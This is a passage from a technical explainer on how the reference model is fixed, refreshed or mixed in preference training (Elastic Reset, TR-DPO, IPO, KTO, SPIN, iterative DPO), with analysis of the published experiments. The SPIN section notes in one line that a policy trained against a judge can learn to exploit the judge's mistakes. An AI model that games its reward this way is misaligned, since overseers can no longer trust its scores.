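"After each step" most naturally means after each gradient step. If so, the usual explanation doesn't work for IMDB, because almost none of the starting model is left in the average by the time of the reset. Copying the starting weights into the average would then barely change the next reset.

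The resets could still help by smoothing the weights. If the policy's weights jitter independently from step to step around a steady path, averaging with $\eta = 0.995$ reduces the jitter to about 5% of its size. Some of the drift may be such jitter, which averaging could remove without losing much reward. One could test this by training with ordinary PPO, keeping the same average without ever resetting to it, and evaluating the averaged weights at the end. If they did as well as Elastic Reset, the benefit would come from averaging.

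The timing of evaluation also matters. Just after a reset, the policy is an average of weights, unlike a PPO policy at the same step. Just before a reset, the policy has had the whole interval to gain reward and drift. A fair comparison should therefore follow reward and drift through the whole run, and Noukhovitch and colleagues did plot one against the other.

The penalty may also change after a reset. By default, AllenAI's library adjusts β during training to keep the KL divergence near its target, and with the usual settings each adjustment is at most 4%. If the Elastic Reset runs kept this rule, a reset that took the KL divergence below its target would lead the library to reduce β, by up to half over 17 adjustments. Part of the policy's quick recovery could then come from the weaker penalty.

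### What the ablations can separate

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested resets to the starting model alone and to the average alone, and varied the decay rate, β and the reset frequency. They attribute the policy's quick recovery after a reset to the average. The calculation above helps show when these variants differ.

Over two resets, again with $\eta = 0.995$, resetting to the starting model always returns the policy's position to zero. If the policy is reset only to the average, the average continues from its current value and never returns to the starting weights.

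| Updates between resets | Reset to the starting model | Elastic Reset | Reset to the average only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 121 | 148 |
| 1,700 | 0 | 3,002 | 3,002 |

At 1,700 updates, Elastic Reset and the average-only version are practically the same algorithm. A clear difference between them in an experiment would have to come from chance, less frequent updates of the average, or some other difference in the code. At 17 updates, both versions stay close to the starting model after a reset, so comparing them is a weak test of whether keeping past progress helps.

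The decay rate and the reset frequency also need to change together. For decay rates near one, the share of starting weights left at a reset is approximately

$$\eta^n \approx e^{-n(1-\eta)}$$

For example, a run that resets every 1,700 updates needs a decay rate of about 0.9994 for the average to keep a 37% share of the starting weights. At that interval, raising the decay rate from 0.99 to 0.995 roughly doubles how far back a reset moves the policy, from 99 to 199 updates, but the average still contains almost nothing of the starting model.

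The effect of β is harder to separate. A stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model, so there is less drift for a reset to undo. If the penalty makes the policy stop changing well before the reset, the average catches up, and resetting the policy to it changes almost nothing. A reset has the most effect while the policy is still changing. Tests at a single value of β can't show whether a stronger penalty would give the same benefit as resets.

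### From resetting the policy to moving the reference

Noukhovitch later worked with Ackermann and colleagues on experiments with reference refreshes. They cite Elastic Reset and Nikishin and colleagues' work as precedents for resetting on a schedule, without waiting for the reward to stop rising. Their main comparisons on summarization and instruction-following include ordinary KL penalties but not Elastic Reset, so they don't show which kind of reset works better.

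Zhang and Ba's EMA anchor pulls the policy toward itself at every step, whereas the average in Elastic Reset affects training only at resets.

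## Updating the reference within a single DPO run

TR-DPO updates the reference model during an ordinary DPO run. The preference pairs stay the same throughout, and the policy generates no new answers to be judged. Gorbatovski and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2025, along with versions for two related losses, as a way to reduce overoptimization when training without a separate reward model.

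### Soft and hard updates

Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ the reference's. The soft update mixes some of the policy into the reference after every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

The hard update is a reference refresh every $\tau$ steps.

With $\alpha = 0$, or with $\tau$ longer than the run, the method is plain DPO. The loss treats the reference as a constant in both versions, so gradients change only the policy. Averaging the weights of the policy and the reference works because they begin as the same network. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually give a useless model.

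The updates take little time. On UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, soft updates lengthened DPO training by 4.0% and refreshes by 2.9%. However, they rule out computing the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and then removing the model from memory, as one can with a fixed reference.

### How a refresh changes the gradient

For one preference pair, let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio margin, which measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since it last matched the reference:

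$$\Delta = \frac{h(y_w) - h(y_l)}{\beta}$$

Here $h$ is DPO's implicit reward, defined earlier. Dividing by β leaves the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. The gradient of the DPO loss for that pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The part in brackets sets the direction, and $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls as the margin Δ grows. With β = 0.05 and a margin of 40, the weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. A margin of 40 is less extreme than it sounds, because the margin is summed over all the tokens in both answers. A refresh makes the two models identical again, so the margin returns to zero and the weight to 0.5, about four times its previous value.

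The curvature of the loss changes too. Its second derivatives contain the factor $\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.10 in the example. Gorbatovski and colleagues base their case on this flattening. They hypothesize that once both answers in a pair have begun to lose probability to text outside the dataset, a flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse. A refresh restores the curvature, which they think might let the run recover.

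The reference appears in the gradient formula only through the weight, so a refresh changes how strongly each pair pushes the policy but not the direction of the push. Right after a refresh, every pair has a weight of 0.5, including pairs that the policy had already learned well.

With a fixed reference, pairs therefore lose influence as the policy learns them, which slows training. If the reference matched the policy at every step, each pair's weight would stay at 0.5 and training would push the two answers apart without limit. Suppose that 75% of labellers prefer one answer. With a fixed reference, the optimal difference in implicit reward is log 3, which reproduces the 75%. Refreshing the reference and training to the optimum again adds another log 3, measured against the starting model. After three rounds in total, the difference corresponds to a 96% preference, although still only 75%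 of labellers prefer that answer.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), another reason for TR-DPO is that the policy moves so far from a "stale" reference that the KL penalty dominates the loss. That explanation suits reinforcement learning with a separate KL penalty better than DPO, whose loss has no such term.

### The IPO and KTO versions

IPO (identity preference optimization) uses the same margin but gives it a target:

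$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right]$$

At β = 0.01, the target margin is 50, and the loss pushes the margin back down if it exceeds 50. In TR-IPO, each refresh resets the margin to zero, so the policy is then trained toward a further increase of 50. The case for moving the reference is weaker for IPO because a squared loss has the same curvature in $\Delta$ everywhere. In the IPO derivation, one part of the curvature shrinks near the target, but the other part may not.

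KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) trains on single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. It compares each answer's implicit reward with a baseline, β times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference. Refreshing the reference sets both the reward and the baseline to zero. Gorbatovski and colleagues give no derivation for TR-KTO and rely on experiments.

### A toy problem with one preference pair

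One experiment tested directly for leaking probability on a problem small enough to track every possible output. A tiny recurrent network chose among nine sequences of actions. It first trained on three of them for 50 epochs, then on a single preference between two of those three for 200 epochs. The seven sequences outside that pair stood for text outside the preference data.

With a fixed reference, DPO and IPO moved probability to the seven outside sequences, on average over 100 random seeds. With soft updates at $\alpha = 0.6$ or a refresh every eight steps, the outside sequences lost probability and the preferred one gained. KTO didn't move probability to the outside sequences even with a fixed reference.

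This fits the hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that fixed-reference DPO may just have made less progress in 200 epochs. With only one pair, DPO and TR-DPO have the same gradient direction at any given point, and only the step size differs. If the steps were small and used the plain gradient, both methods would follow the same path through weight space, with TR-DPO moving faster. Longer training or a higher learning rate would test this explanation. In a real dataset, updating the reference also changes how much each pair contributes to the gradient relative to the others, which the toy problem can't show.

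### Dialogue and summarization with Pythia

The main comparisons used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on helpful and harmless dialogue (about 161,000 preference pairs) and summaries of Reddit posts (about 73,000). GPT-4 compared the outputs of each pair of models on 500 test prompts. The table gives some results for the smallest model at β = 0.05, with ties left out.

| Update | Dialogue: TR-DPO wins | Dialogue: DPO wins | Summaries: TR-DPO wins | Summaries: DPO wins |
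|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 200 | 189 | 206 | 243 |
| Soft, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 212 | 162 | 233 | 206 |
| Soft, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 196 | 208 | 95 | 377 |
| Hard, $\tau = 64$ | 148 | 255 | 152 | 298 |
| Hard, $\tau = 512$ | 209 | 171 | 237 | 210 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues report p-values of 0.0007 for dialogue and 0.049 for summaries at $\alpha = 0.6$. These values match a one-sided test that treats the two models' wins as separate samples, but the wins come from the same 500 comparisons. A one-sided sign test, which ignores ties, gives about 0.006 for dialogue and 0.11 for summaries. The dialogue result is still convincing, but the summary result could easily be chance. Both results also look somewhat stronger than they are because $\alpha = 0.6$ was the best of eight settings on the same test prompts.

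The next experiments used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\tau = 512$ for all three losses, three model sizes and two tasks. Of the 18 comparisons, the refreshed models won more often than they lost in 15, and the softly updated ones did so in 10. At 6.9 billion parameters, soft TR-DPO lost to DPO on both tasks.

Gorbatovski and colleagues highlight the refreshed models with 6.9 billion parameters on the summarization task, where wins exceeded losses by 8.4 points for DPO, 14.3 for IPO and 15.0 for KTO. These gains are hard to explain. One pass through the data in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps, so with $\tau = 512$ the reference is refreshed only once, with 61 steps left, when the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak. A refresh that late should make little difference, so either the code counted steps differently or much of the gap came from other differences between the runs.

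### Instruction-following with Llama-3

The results for Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters look stronger. The base model went through SFT on chat data and was then trained on UltraFeedback, with $\alpha = 0.8$ or $\tau = 32$. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares the model's answers with a baseline's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The starting model scored 8.5.

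| Loss | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts scored by the same judge, DPO scored 15.9 with a fixed reference, 21.3 with soft updates and 20.2 with refreshes. The gains were smaller when training began from Llama-3-Instruct, which had already been through preference training. Its length-controlled score rose from 40.3 with a fixed reference to 43.5 with soft updates and 42.8 with refreshes, and on Arena-Hard refreshes did no better than a fixed reference.

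Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues, whose set-up they copied. Any difference in code or tuning between the two groups would therefore count as an effect of moving the reference. The TR-DPO sweep of refresh intervals avoids this problem because it doesn't use the borrowed baseline. TR-DPO scored 20.3 at $\tau = 256$, which allows one refresh in the run, and 21.7, 24.3 and 27.7 as the interval was halved to 128, 64 and 32. More frequent refreshes seem to have raised the score by at least 7 points, though Gorbatovski and colleagues picked the best interval on the same benchmark.

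Another weakness, which Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge, is that nearly all their evidence relies on GPT-4 as the judge. The UltraFeedback labels also come from AI models, so fitting them more closely might improve a policy's ratings from GPT-4 more than its ratings from people.

### Quality at the same distance from the starting model

Updating the reference lets the policy move further from the starting model, and TR-DPO might do better just for that reason. To check this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model at several values of β. They measured the KL divergence between the starting model and each trained policy, and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

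At small divergences, average ratings were about the same with fixed and moving references. At larger ones, quality fell earlier with a fixed reference, while the TR methods reached a higher peak. The same pattern appeared among models with equally varied outputs. At most settings, TR-DPO also produced shorter answers than DPO at a similar divergence, so a preference for long answers doesn't explain the gain.

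They also compared two runs with about the same divergence, DPO with β = 0.01 and TR-DPO with β = 0.03. TR-DPO kept more probability on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so its higher rating didn't come from making rejected answers less likely. They infer that it matters more to keep probability from shifting to other text.

This is the paper's best evidence that updating the reference does more than loosen the constraint. It comes from one small model and one dataset, with GPT-4 as the only rater.

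*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes TR-DPO as preventing excessive divergence, but this is true only of divergence from the current reference. The best TR-DPO policies ended up further from the starting model than the best DPO policies.

### Where the updates fail

Training and the generated text both became unstable when the reference was updated too fast, at $\alpha = 0.9$ or with refreshes fewer than 16 steps apart, and Gorbatovski and colleagues left these runs out of their tables. The instability is what the gradient formula would suggest, since the weight has no time to fall between updates. How often the reference can safely be refreshed also depends on the model. Refreshing every 64 steps made the small Pythia model much worse than standard DPO did, while Llama-3 did best with a refresh every 32 steps.

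TR-KTO was more fragile. On dialogue with the small Pythia model, it was roughly level with KTO for $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6, but it lost at least 75% of comparisons at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. It also lost 79% at $\tau = 1{,}024$, where the reference is refreshed only once, late in training. The pattern looks more like erratic training than an effect of the reference's speed, which should leave the slowest settings closest to ordinary KTO. On Llama-3, TR-KTO beat the published KTO score at every $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, though only barely at 0.8.

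A low β can also cause repetition. With soft updates at $\alpha = 0.6$ and β = 0.01, the small Pythia model began to repeat words, which made its answers longer. A low β and a fast-moving reference both let the policy move more freely, so β has to go up when the reference moves faster.

The results for soft and hard updates are difficult to reconcile. If the soft update runs after every step, a reference with $\alpha = 0.1$ trails the policy by about nine steps. With a hard refresh every 64 steps, the average lag is about 32 steps. The soft reference is closer to the policy, so it should be the riskier choice. Yet on dialogue it was about level with DPO, while the refreshed model lost badly. On Llama-3 the order was reversed, with $\alpha = 0.1$ scoring 17.2 on AlpacaEval 2, below plain DPO, and refreshing every 32 steps scoring 27.7.

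One possible explanation is that the experiments mixed the weights less often than the paper describes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, TR-DPO applies the mixing formula only once every fixed number of steps. Anyone who copies $\alpha = 0.6$ from the paper should check how often their software applies it.

### Effects on other abilities

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested retention with MixEval, which combines questions from many existing benchmarks. They don't list how many questions come from each benchmark, but the spacing of the scores suggests it. For example, every GPQA and WinoGrande score is 0, 25 or 50, which suggests that each has four questions. The last column gives the question counts that fit the published scores, assuming the grader marks mathematics answers in tenths of a point. The other figures are for Llama-3-Base.

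| Test | Starting model | DPO | Soft TR-DPO | Hard TR-DPO | Likely questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval average | 64.76 | 71.16 | 71.06 | 71.25 | – |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.9 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 105 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.2 | 78.0 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 40 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 41.0 | 54.8 | 52.3 | 51.3 | 31 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 4 |
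| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 4 |

The averages are nearly the same for all three methods. On PIQA, DPO lost some of the starting model's ability and TR-DPO kept it, but DPO and soft TR-DPO differ by only six questions. The 6-point drop on GSM8K amounts to between two and three questions, and the 25-point drop on WinoGrande amounts to one.

With the other losses and Llama-3-Instruct included, moving the reference lowered the MATH score in 10 of 12 comparisons and raised the GSM8K score in 9 of 12. Some of the drops on MATH were large. On Llama-3-Instruct, DPO scored 65.2 with a fixed reference and 51.6 with refreshes. All 12 comparisons use the same few problems, so they are not independent evidence of a loss, but they are a good reason to run the full MATH test before using a TR method on a model that will be used for mathematics.

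The Llama-3-Base runs are also a weak test of whether a moving reference prevents the alignment tax, because every method raised the average by about 6 points. Llama-3-Instruct did show a clear loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used knowledge test, but moving the reference barely changed it. The score fell from 44.9 to 39.5 after DPO, 40.0 after soft TR-DPO and 38.4 after hard TR-DPO.

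Updating the reference did not protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time against every model, with or without reference updates.

### A test with a gold reward model

Ackermann and colleagues included TR-DPO in their 2026 experiments on the same summarization task. A gold reward model labelled the preference pairs and judged the results, which avoids the mismatch between AI labels and a different AI judge. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

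| Model | Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

TR-DPO was slightly worse on both Pythia models and slightly better on both Qwen models, for an average gain of 0.3 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues had reported a small gain in summarization on one of these models, Pythia 2.8B.

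In the same experiments, refreshes helped reinforcement learning with a reward model much more than they helped DPO. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that refreshes steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in an answer produces a large and probably mistaken change in its score. If so, DPO may benefit less because it doesn't use a reward model and has no such peaks to avoid.

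It may also matter that in reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers after each refresh and receives scores for them, while TR-DPO reuses the same labeled pairs. The refresh in TR-DPO only changes how strongly each pair affects the policy's updates. Huang and colleagues point out that generating new answers and updating the reference are separate choices. One online version of IPO, for instance, samples new answers from the policy but keeps its reference fixed.

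The near-tie is a reason not to expect a gain from TR-DPO by default, but it doesn't rule out a benefit on other tasks. The method is sensitive to its update settings, and the large gains on Llama-3 were in general instruction-following, which this test didn't cover.

### Later variants

*TUR-DPO* (2026) also found small effects. It introduces an uncertainty-aware DPO variant and compares a frozen reference with an EMA anchor (decay rate 0.995) on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The EMA anchor raised the score from 62.4 to 62.8 on GSM8K and from 44.7 to 45.1 on open question answering. On the full GSM8K test of about 1,320 problems, a 0.4-point gain is about five problems.

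Calibration improved a little more. The calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.094 to 0.087 on GSM8K and from 0.102 to 0.096 on question answering. *TUR-DPO* recommends the moving reference where it is available but describes the fixed one as competitive.

*ATLAS* (2026) offers a theoretical argument for a method called EvoDPO, in which each stage uses the previous stage's optimal policy as its reference. Let $q$ be any policy one would like to match, and $R(\pi)$ the average reward of a policy. If training fully solves each stage, then the shortfall at stage $t$ has an upper bound:

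$$R(q) - R(\pi_t) \le \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_t)\big]$$

If $q$ and the reward stay the same, the intermediate terms cancel when the stages are added up. The total shortfall is then at most $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$, however many stages there are, so the average shortfall per stage shrinks towards zero as the number of stages grows. In the earlier two-answer example, with $q$ always giving the better answer, the shortfalls over five rounds add up to about 1.2, below the bound of log 5, or 1.61. *ATLAS* also covers targets that change over time, which add a further term to the bound. The result applies only to the reward used in training, so it does not cover overoptimization.

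### Limiting how far the reference can move

None of these methods limits how far the reference can move. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with image generators in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, and their version of DPO compares how well the policy and the reference predict the noise in preferred and rejected images.

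Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost the ability to produce plausible images when the reference was refreshed every 32 steps. The proposed explanation is that the reference deteriorated along with the policy. Once the reference produces poor images, staying close to it no longer protects the policy.

They kept the refreshes but added a check on the reference:

1. Take a small sample of preferred images from the training batch.
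2. Measure the noise-prediction loss of the reference and of the original model on these images.
3. Use the absolute difference between the two losses as an estimate of the reference's divergence from the original model.
4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, stop updating the reference.

The threshold was 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Because the check uses the absolute difference, it stops the updates whether the reference becomes much better or much worse at predicting the noise.

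Kang and colleagues compared each trained model with the original on five automatic measures of image quality and averaged the win rates. DPO with a fixed reference won 69.4% of the time, and adding the limited refreshes raised this to 76.8%. The full method, which also makes two changes to how training handles noise levels, reached 78.8%. With the limit in place, the method beat fixed-reference DPO at all three refresh intervals they tried.

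They also tested other ways to let the policy move further. Raising the learning rate fivefold cut the win rate to 24.4%. Dividing β by five gave 69.5%, almost the same as the baseline, and returning the reference to the original model whenever it passed the threshold gave 69.6%. At least in this setting, the gain from moving the reference didn't come from a looser penalty alone.

However, part of the gain may reflect a weak starting point. Plain fine-tuning on the preferred images, with no reference model, scored 76.8%, the same as DPO with limited refreshes. The full method added only about 1 point to a diffusion version of KTO and less than 1 point to DSPO, another preference loss.

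The same check would be easy to build for a language model by measuring the reference's KL divergence from the starting model on held-out prompts. Once the updates stop, the reference is fixed and the penalty again limits how far the policy can move in total. The image experiments don't indicate what threshold would suit text.

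## Choosing the reference for each new round of preference data

TR-DPO moves the reference while the preference pairs stay the same. Iterative preference optimization renews the pairs too, so the policy learns from comparisons between answers it has recently written. Each round has four steps:

1. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have people, a reward model or a language model pick a better and a worse answer.
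3. Choose a reference and train on the new pairs, usually with the DPO loss.
4. Start the next round with the resulting policy.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the policy also acts as the judge in step 2, so new labels cost very little, but any bias in the model's judgement feeds back into its training.

A round needs both a set of weights from which to start training and a reference. These are often the same model, but they don't have to be. The main options for the reference are:

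| Reference | Case for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The last round's policy | It wrote the answers in the new pairs, and the policy has room to keep improving | Drift and mistakes build up over the rounds |
| The starting model | It limits the total movement, and one bad round can't spoil it | The policy may run out of room to improve |
| A mixture of the two | The policy can move further but keeps a tie to the starting model | There is one more setting to tune |
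| Another model | It may already be better than the policy | It may be too different from the policy |

### The last policy or the starting model

Using the last policy as the reference keeps the new policy close to the model that produced the training data. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this choice by training Gemma-2B on new pairs collected before every step. Some runs kept the SFT model as the reference, and others used the policy that had just generated the answers. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat human-written ones, averaged over three runs.

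| Loss | Summaries: SFT reference | Summaries: latest policy | Helpfulness: SFT reference | Helpfulness: latest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.2% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.5% |
| IPO | 83.7% | 88.6% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| SLiC (a hinge loss) | 82.6% | 90.1% | 90.3% | 92.5% |

The latest policy was the better reference in every case, and on a harmlessness task it raised the win rate by another 0.8 to 1.8 points. But the same reward model labeled the pairs and judged the results, so these win rates can't reveal overoptimization.

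Updating the reference before every step also removes the penalty, since every pair then has a weight of 0.5 and β only scales the step. On average, each step raises the policy's chance of beating its own current answers, and nothing keeps it close to where it started. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout, so a smaller β might have narrowed the gap for the SFT reference.

The missing penalty may also explain why training was unstable. The runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and freezes the rest. With one adapter, quality collapsed early in training. A moving average of the policy as the reference didn't prevent this unless the average moved so slowly that it was practically fixed. Training five adapters and merging them stabilized the runs.

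When people do the labeling, a few large rounds are more realistic. With the same total number of pairs, going from one labeling phase to two raised DPO's win rate from 72.0% to 80.2% on summaries and from 82.2% to 89.1% on helpfulness. The second phase used both new answers and a new reference, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Overoptimization across rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a gold reward model to test whether new labels prevent overoptimization. They ran four rounds of PPO on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In each round, the gold model labeled the policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and a much smaller reward model was trained on those labels.

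New preference labels reduced overoptimization. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model each time kept a positive score even at high divergences. Training the reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked better than using only the newest pairs or a sample. Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

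Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for the policy in each round:

- **The SFT model.** This was the most reliable choice, although each round has to repeat the earlier optimization.
- **The last policy.** After overoptimizing again in the second round, these runs never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to a loss of variety in the answers.
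- **A point between the last round's initial and final weights.** The idea comes from WARP, a weight-averaging method. The average score improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarts from the SFT model, and the worst runs didn't recover. Larger reward models helped.

With the interpolated start, the KL reference moved too, because the penalty compared the policy with its initial weights. But β was only 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 lowered the reward by 0.02. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about where to start each round. It shows that new labels may come too late for a policy that has already overoptimized, and changing the reference alone doesn't undo the damage in its weights.

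### Self-play against human-written answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no judge. It takes each preferred answer from an SFT dataset and uses the previous round's policy both to generate the rejected answer and as the reference. The policy thus learns to distinguish human answers from its own earlier ones.

The ideal result of a round follows from the DPO loss. Let $p$ be the distribution of the human answers and $\pi_k$ the last policy. The best possible classifier scores an answer by $\log p(y\mid x) - \log \pi_k(y\mid x)$. Setting DPO's implicit reward equal to this score gives

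$$\pi_{k+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\,1-1/\beta}\; p(y\mid x)^{\,1/\beta}$$

From this kind of update, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{k+1}) \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

At β = 2, each round at least halves the divergence of the human answers from the policy. This guarantee holds if training fully solves every round and β is at least 1. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the exponents in the update are −9 and 10, so a fully solved round would overshoot the human distribution.

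SPIN can only train the policy to match its dataset. Once it does, the preferred and rejected answers come from the same distribution, and the policy has nothing left to learn from comparing them. Rounds that use a judge don't have this limit, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In practice, SPIN can be unstable from round to round. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* that the published code draws the rejected answers from the last two policies instead of only the last one. They tested both versions on Gemma-2B, with slight additional regularization toward the starting model. Over three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rose from 46.65 to 47.60 with two policies, but only from 46.63 to 46.69 with one.

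The largest difference was in school mathematics, where the final scores were 21.2 and 18.1. The two versions already differed by 1.1 points after the first round, when their procedures were still identical, so part of the gap is due to chance. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly in both versions.

### Mixing the last policy with the starting model

The extra tie in those experiments is a second KL penalty. Alami and colleagues give a share $\alpha$ of the penalty to the last policy, $\pi_{\text{prev}}$, and the rest to the starting model, $\pi_0$. The two penalties are equivalent to one penalty with a mixed reference:

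$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{prev}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}}{F(x)}$$

$F(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The reference is a *geometric mixture* because it averages the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the last policy gives the better one with probability 0.9 and the starting model with probability 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the better answer's weight is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.2} \approx 0.424$ and the other's is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.8} \approx 0.283$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the better answer a reference probability of 0.6.

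The mixture changes where repeated rounds lead. With a fixed reward and fully solved rounds, refreshing the reference with the last policy loosens the constraint indefinitely (the $\beta/i$ result). With a mixed reference, the policy approaches a limit:

$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/((1-\alpha)\beta)}$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference with the smaller penalty $(1-\alpha)\beta$. The table shows the probability of the better answer in the earlier example, where that answer starts at 0.2 and has a reward advantage of 1, with β = 1.

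| Share $\alpha$ of the last policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model only) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 1 (last policy only) | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1 |

At $\alpha = 0.95$, three rounds end almost where they would with no tie. Alami and colleagues used this value for their reported results because the models improved little from round to round when $\alpha$ was below 0.8. Their models gave better answers than plain SPIN models in the humanities and science categories of MT-Bench, a conversation test, but each category has only ten questions, so this is weak evidence for the second penalty.

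In SPIN, mixing the starting model into the reference also changes the ideal next policy. If the last policy already matches the human answers, the ideal next policy is the mixed reference, which lies partway back towards the starting model.

The mixture is easy to use in a DPO loss because $F(x)$ cancels, just as $Z(x)$ does, leaving only the two models' log-probabilities to average. Sampling from the mixture is harder because a language model writes one token at a time, and mixing the two models' next-token probabilities doesn't produce the mixture over whole answers. Alami and colleagues trained a separate sampler to approximate the mixture so that the rejected answers would come from the reference, but performance got worse from the second round onwards.

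Nash-MD, a 2023 method by Munos and colleagues, sets up a game in which each policy is trained to write answers that the judge prefers to its opponent's. A geometric mixture of the current policy and the starting model is both the opponent and the anchor for the next update. Magnetic preference optimization (2024) uses two separate anchors instead. One penalty limits each step away from the current policy, and another pulls the policy towards a "magnet" model that changes only at intervals. Replacing the magnet with a newer policy weakens the tie to the starting model.

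*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for any number of references. If, as usual, the penalties measure the policy's KL divergence from each reference, the combined reference is the geometric mixture, with one exponent per model. If they measure each reference's KL divergence from the policy, it is an ordinary weighted average of the references' probabilities.

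The choice between a geometric mixture and an ordinary average of the references matters most for rare answers. If there are only two possible answers, and one model gives the first 20% of the time while the other gives it 0.01% of the time, an equally weighted geometric mixture gives it about 0.5% of the time and an equally weighted average about 10%. The geometric mixture favors answers that are plausible under every reference, while the average also keeps those that only one reference would give. I would choose the geometric mixture for a model that has to keep its fluency, because a drifted policy can't make an answer likely on its own if the starting model almost rules it out. The average suits a run that needs more variety.

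### Merging the models from earlier rounds

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, build the next reference from the weights of all the models so far, including the SFT model:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} a_t\,\theta^{(t)}, \qquad a_t \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} a_t = 1$$

After each round, the method freezes the models and learns only their shares $a_t$ in a merged model. It trains these shares to make the merged model give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. An extra term rewards an even spread of the shares, since without it almost all the weight goes to one model. The merged model then serves as the fixed reference for the next round of DPO.

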